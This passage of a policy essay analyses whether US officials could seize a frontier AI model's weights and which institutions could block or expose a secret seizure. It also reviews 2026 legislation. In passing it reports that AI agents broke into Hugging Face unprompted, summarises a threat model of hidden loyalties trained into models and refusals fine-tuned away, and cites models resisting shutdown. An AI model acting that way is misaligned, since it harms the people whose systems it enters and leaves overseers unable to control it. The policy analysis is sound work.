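A government could have a good reason to want access quickly. A model might be helping someone carry out a cyberattack, or the developer's managers might be misusing it. People could die if the key holders were asleep, abroad or unwilling to help. The draft standard repeats NIST's advice to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response.

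However, most emergencies would not require a copy of the weights. Officials who wanted to stop the model could order the cloud provider to switch off the machines, and confidential computing would not prevent that. Officials who needed the model to help defend against an attack could use it through the API. Investigators could examine it on the developer's servers. The case for a copy is strongest if the developer can't be trusted or its systems no longer work.

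A developer could prepare for that case by keeping enough holders on call to approve a release within hours. They could release the weights only to protected hardware at a government site and record the release in a tamper-evident log. But officials would control the building, so they might break the protection and keep the weights after the emergency.

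## Which institutions could block or expose a unilateral seizure?

A seizure is unilateral if one branch of government, agency or official carries it out alone. Congress, a developer's board or a cloud provider could block an open seizure or make it very difficult. Most of these checks fail if the seizure is secret, because nobody outside knows about it. Exposing it then depends on the few insiders who know, and on whether they have somewhere safe to report it.

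| Check | Before | During | After | If it is secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Let powers expire, forbid spending | Hold hearings, withhold money | Subpoena, legislate, impeach | Fails unless someone briefs or tips off a member |
| Inspectors general | Audit who can extract weights from government systems | Investigate, warn Congress | Trace copies | Can work, if they keep their jobs and their access |
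| Whistleblowers | Report a plan | Refuse, report | Report | The likeliest route to exposure |
| Board and staff | Decide how to respond to an order | Refuse, sue, resign | Withhold later models | Fails if officials go to the cloud provider |
| Cloud provider | Promise to contest orders | Insist on a judge's signature | Supply access records | Depends on the provider, which may be under a gag order |
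| Investors | Press for better security | Lobby | Sue, sell | Fails |
| American states | Protect whistleblowers | Sue | Investigate | Mostly fails |
| Other countries | Threaten retaliation | Protest | Restrict trade | Fails unless their spies find out |
| Press | Report a plan | Publicise it | Investigate | Needs a source |

### Congress

Congress can limit the Defense Production Act when it comes up for renewal, or let it lapse, but a president could then try to use section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, which has no expiry date.

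Congress can also forbid agencies to spend money on a seizure. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so a spending ban would mainly restrict the machines and staff needed to run the model. Officials have evaded such bans before. In 1984 Congress cut off money for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and White House staff secretly kept them supplied, partly with the proceeds of arms sales to Iran. The scheme became public in late 1986, after Nicaragua shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales.

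The president must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities and promptly report illegal ones. For the most sensitive covert actions, he may limit notice to eight senior members of Congress, but the law defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad. Copying an American company's weights at home would hardly qualify, so the full committees should be told. That assumes officials obey the law and regard the copying as an intelligence activity.

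A briefing may not achieve much either. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller was briefed on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme but could not discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. He handwrote a letter of concern to Vice President Dick Cheney and locked away a copy. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. A member willing to break secrecy could do more than Rockefeller did, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress.

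After a seizure, a congressional committee can subpoena records and witnesses, but officials can resist for years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021. A company usually has weaker grounds for refusing, so a committee might learn more quickly from the cloud provider than from the agency.

### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

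Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies, with broad access to their agency's records and a duty to report serious problems to Congress. They could check who can extract a model from a classified network before anything goes wrong. The defence secretary can stop his department's inspector general from investigating some intelligence and operational matters, but the inspector general must then tell Congress.

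Inspectors general are less independent in practice than they are in law. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the required notice. That September a judge ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

An intelligence employee or contractor who learned of a seizure could report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. It reached Congress only because the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, was willing to contradict his superior and tell the intelligence committees that it existed. They had it within three weeks, and Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

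Employees of a developer have fewer protections. California law protects some who report catastrophic risks, but it covers risks from the developer's own activities, not from a government taking a copy of the weights. A draft federal AI law published in June included whistleblower protections (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*). Its sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026) of the main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, lists no such protections.

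*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. The paper's example is worried employees at a developer who don't know whom to call. The hotline would help them report a reckless company. But a hotline run by the executive branch would be the wrong place to report the executive branch itself, so Congress would need its own channel.

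### Companies and their investors

A company's board can decide in advance to contest any order for its weights, and can split the decryption keys so that several people must agree to a release. Employees have leverage too. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees could put similar pressure on executives inclined to give in to the government, but only if they knew about the demand.

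American telephone companies faced a comparable choice after the attacks of September 2001, when the National Security Agency asked them for customers' call records without a court order. Qwest refused and AT&T cooperated. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, disclosed documents about a secret room in San Francisco where the agency's equipment received copies of internet traffic. Customers sued, and in 2008 Congress granted immunity from those lawsuits to the companies that had helped.

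The case is discouraging for a developer because Qwest's refusal protected only Qwest's customers. A developer whose model sits with three cloud providers would likewise need all three to refuse. The companies that cooperated also escaped the lawsuits, so a provider's lawyers may not worry much about helping. Klein's part is more encouraging, since he was a technician rather than an executive, and even a secret room needed technicians to wire it.

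Investors would have good reason to oppose an open seizure, and some of the largest are cloud providers with their own lobbyists. However, investors could do almost nothing about a secret seizure. Listed companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the attorney general can delay the disclosure on national security grounds.

### Would exclusive control make a coup easier?

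Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), give a reason to care about these checks that goes beyond property rights. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, and many coups have failed because these people refused. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would no longer need them. The authors identify three dangers:

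- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them instead of to the law.
- Someone could train hidden loyalties into systems that others then trust.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

The paper recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, have several independent groups audit them for hidden loyalties, and secure the weights. Developers should also share capabilities with several institutions so that nobody has them alone. The paper recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and let no one person direct enough systems to take power. It also advises against merging frontier development into a single project unless other risks make that necessary.

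Seizing the weights would weaken several of these safeguards. The developer's staff could no longer notice strange requests or cut off the user, and officials could fine-tune their copy until it stopped refusing illegal orders.

The argument is much less convincing for today's models. They can write software and search for flaws in computer systems, but they cannot hold a city. Competing developers also overtake one another within weeks, so a copied model would not give anyone exclusive control for long. Both limits could disappear if automated research gave one developer a large and lasting lead. Safeguards are easier to build before that happens, which is probably the best reason to take the argument seriously now.

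#### The case for government control

If frontier models become as important as armies, it would be strange to let a handful of companies decide who may use them and for what, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Davidson and his co-authors don't dispute this, and they include the heads of AI companies among the people who might attempt a coup. They argue against exclusive control by anyone, so a developer can't use their argument to claim that the weights are safest with the company.

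Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a state might have to act against a developer. A company's model is speeding up its research tenfold, and the safety team asks for a pause, but the leadership refuses because it fears competitors. They say the government should halt development within 48 hours, secure the weights and bring in experts, and they expect it would later nationalise AI development. The scenario is speculative, but there is some precedent for companies losing control of their systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to.

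The government could secure the weights without giving officials a working copy. It could seal the servers, post guards and require a judge to approve anyone's access.

Democratic accountability supports letting Congress decide by law when the state may take a model, with oversight from courts and committees. It gives little support to a defence secretary who takes one on his own authority, since voters can hardly judge a decision they never hear about. Because several approvals take time, a sensible rule would let one official stop a model immediately but require a second branch's approval before anyone copied it.

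### What the proposals of 2026 would do

None of the main proposals of 2026 would forbid the government from taking a model's weights. Those still pending in Congress will expire on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the secretary made a new finding. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds.

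The bill would also make this procedure the only way any official, including the president, could limit a model because of such a risk. Had it been law in June, it might have forced Commerce to use the procedure instead of export controls. It would not stop officials from demanding a copy of the model, because handing one over leaves the developer free to keep using the model, and officials could say they needed the copy for defence, not because the model was dangerous.

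The bill therefore doesn't address seizure, though one part might give officials leverage. An order can depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", so a secretary could conceivably suspend a model until the developer moved the weights to a government-approved site. That would stretch the bill's purpose, but the developer might have to wait weeks before a court could review the order.

Its reporting rules would be more useful for exposing a secret seizure. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to the weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident. But the reports would go to an under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints, so if one part of the executive branch took the weights, the developer would be reporting it to another part. Congress would get only an annual summary, without company names or anything that would compromise national security.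 According to Lori Trahan's office, state attorneys general could choose to receive reports, which would put some information outside the federal government's control.

The largest developers would also have to give a licensed outside organisation access to their records, staff and systems. It might well notice an unexplained release of a decryption key. It would not be fully independent, because the same under secretary would issue its licence and could revoke it.

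Jay Obernolte's office announced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it by November and might go ahead without Obernolte, a Republican. Her version would expand incident reporting and let states keep stricter laws. She could easily add a rule requiring developers to notify Congress, as well as the Commerce Department, of any government access to their weights.

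#### Shutdown orders by Homeland Security

The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, such as a system resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack.

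A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights, and the government would check its compliance, if necessary by inspecting the site. The bill would make a seizure somewhat easier by putting officials near the weights while the company could not legally delete them, though it does not say that inspectors may take a copy. The secretary could also subpoena documents, and a government lawyer might argue that weights are documents. The company could ask for reconsideration or go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

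Another clause would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop their models from running, which could work in their favour, perhaps by accident. Anthropic says it has no such ability for Claude on classified networks. The bill makes no exception for government copies, so a literal reading might give developers the off switch that the Pentagon fears. But Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would probably exclude those copies.

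#### Testing laws

Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have NIST, the standards agency, lead the testing of AI models and would ban software designed to bypass their safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Taking weights is not mentioned in that summary. The Act's effect on a seizure would depend on whether testers used the developer's servers or received a copy of the weights. The ban might also make it harder for an agency to remove a model's refusals, unless the final text exempted the government.

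The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, goes furthest towards enabling a seizure. Developers would have to give the energy secretary, on request, whatever a testing programme needed, which "may include" model weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls the duties "unusually muscular". The bill's stated purpose is evaluation, but the Energy Department owns Los Alamos, which already runs a frontier model on its own supercomputer. Without a clause that limited the use of the weights and required their deletion, the department could keep them and run the model itself.

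#### The accord and embedded evaluators

In September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely concerned with measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord does not authorise or restrain a seizure, and because it is voluntary, it could not bind a president.

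Earlier that month Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. These commitments also don't mention seizure. Evaluators could still help expose a seizure if they could see the access records and were free to report to Congress or the public. A gag order covering them would remove most of that value.

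Wasil and colleagues recommend government auditors, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. These auditors would be better placed than private ones to catch a reckless developer, but they would be a weak safeguard against the executive branch because they would give it a permanent presence close to the weights.

### What the November elections could change

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they will chair the committees and control most subpoenas. The chairs have promised to investigate chip exports, how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. None of these inquiries is about weights, but a committee could easily ask every agency which models it holds and who has the keys, and ask the Pentagon whether it deleted its copies of Claude when it stopped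 using them.

Passing a law will be harder. Democrats need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11, plus about 30 House Republicans. AP reports that members have not agreed on which ideas belong in a final bill. Lau and colleagues write that some incoming committee chairs are also lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take work away from theirs.

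The majorities have more influence over bills the president needs, such as the defence budget or a renewal of the DPA. Democrats could add a rule that no agency may spend money to obtain or run a developer's weights without the developer's written consent or a judge's order. Trump would have to accept it or veto the whole bill. If he signed it, officials could no longer claim Congress had been silent, and the developer would have a much stronger case in court.

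The elections make less difference to covert copying. The leading Democrats in Congress and on the intelligence committees could already receive the most restricted briefings while in the minority. As chairs they can demand records and hold hearings, but they still need to know what to ask for. The Senate's new majority can also refuse to confirm inspectors general it considers too loyal to the president, but it cannot stop him from dismissing good ones.

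### Could a developer leave the country?

Redwood Research argues that a developer that feared its own government probably couldn't move abroad. Taking AI chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so the president could forbid it without asking Congress. A frontier developer would also need to move millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers move at a time. And the company could not hide a move that involved hundreds or thousands of staff.

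An AI company that moved abroad could leave its chips behind, but most of the computing power it needs is in the United States. The US government could also press chip makers and international banks not to serve it. Redwood Research concludes that threatening to leave gives the company little leverage.

This argument is strong for a company that wants to stay at the frontier, and the June 2026 order showed how quickly Commerce can act. The argument is weaker for the weights alone, which fit on a portable drive. Redwood Research replies that exporting them would be illegal and that a powerful model appearing abroad without a long training run would look suspicious. Those risks would deter a company that wanted to sell the model, but not necessarily someone who wanted to hide a spare copy.

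Moving abroad might leave the weights less safe, even if the move succeeded. A company incorporated abroad would generally lose the legal protections that American surveillance law gives to US persons, and its new government might have broader powers to take the model. An attempt to leave could also provoke the seizure the company feared, by giving officials an emergency to cite. A developer worried about the US government is probably better off staying in the United States with its weights, where it can at least go to court.
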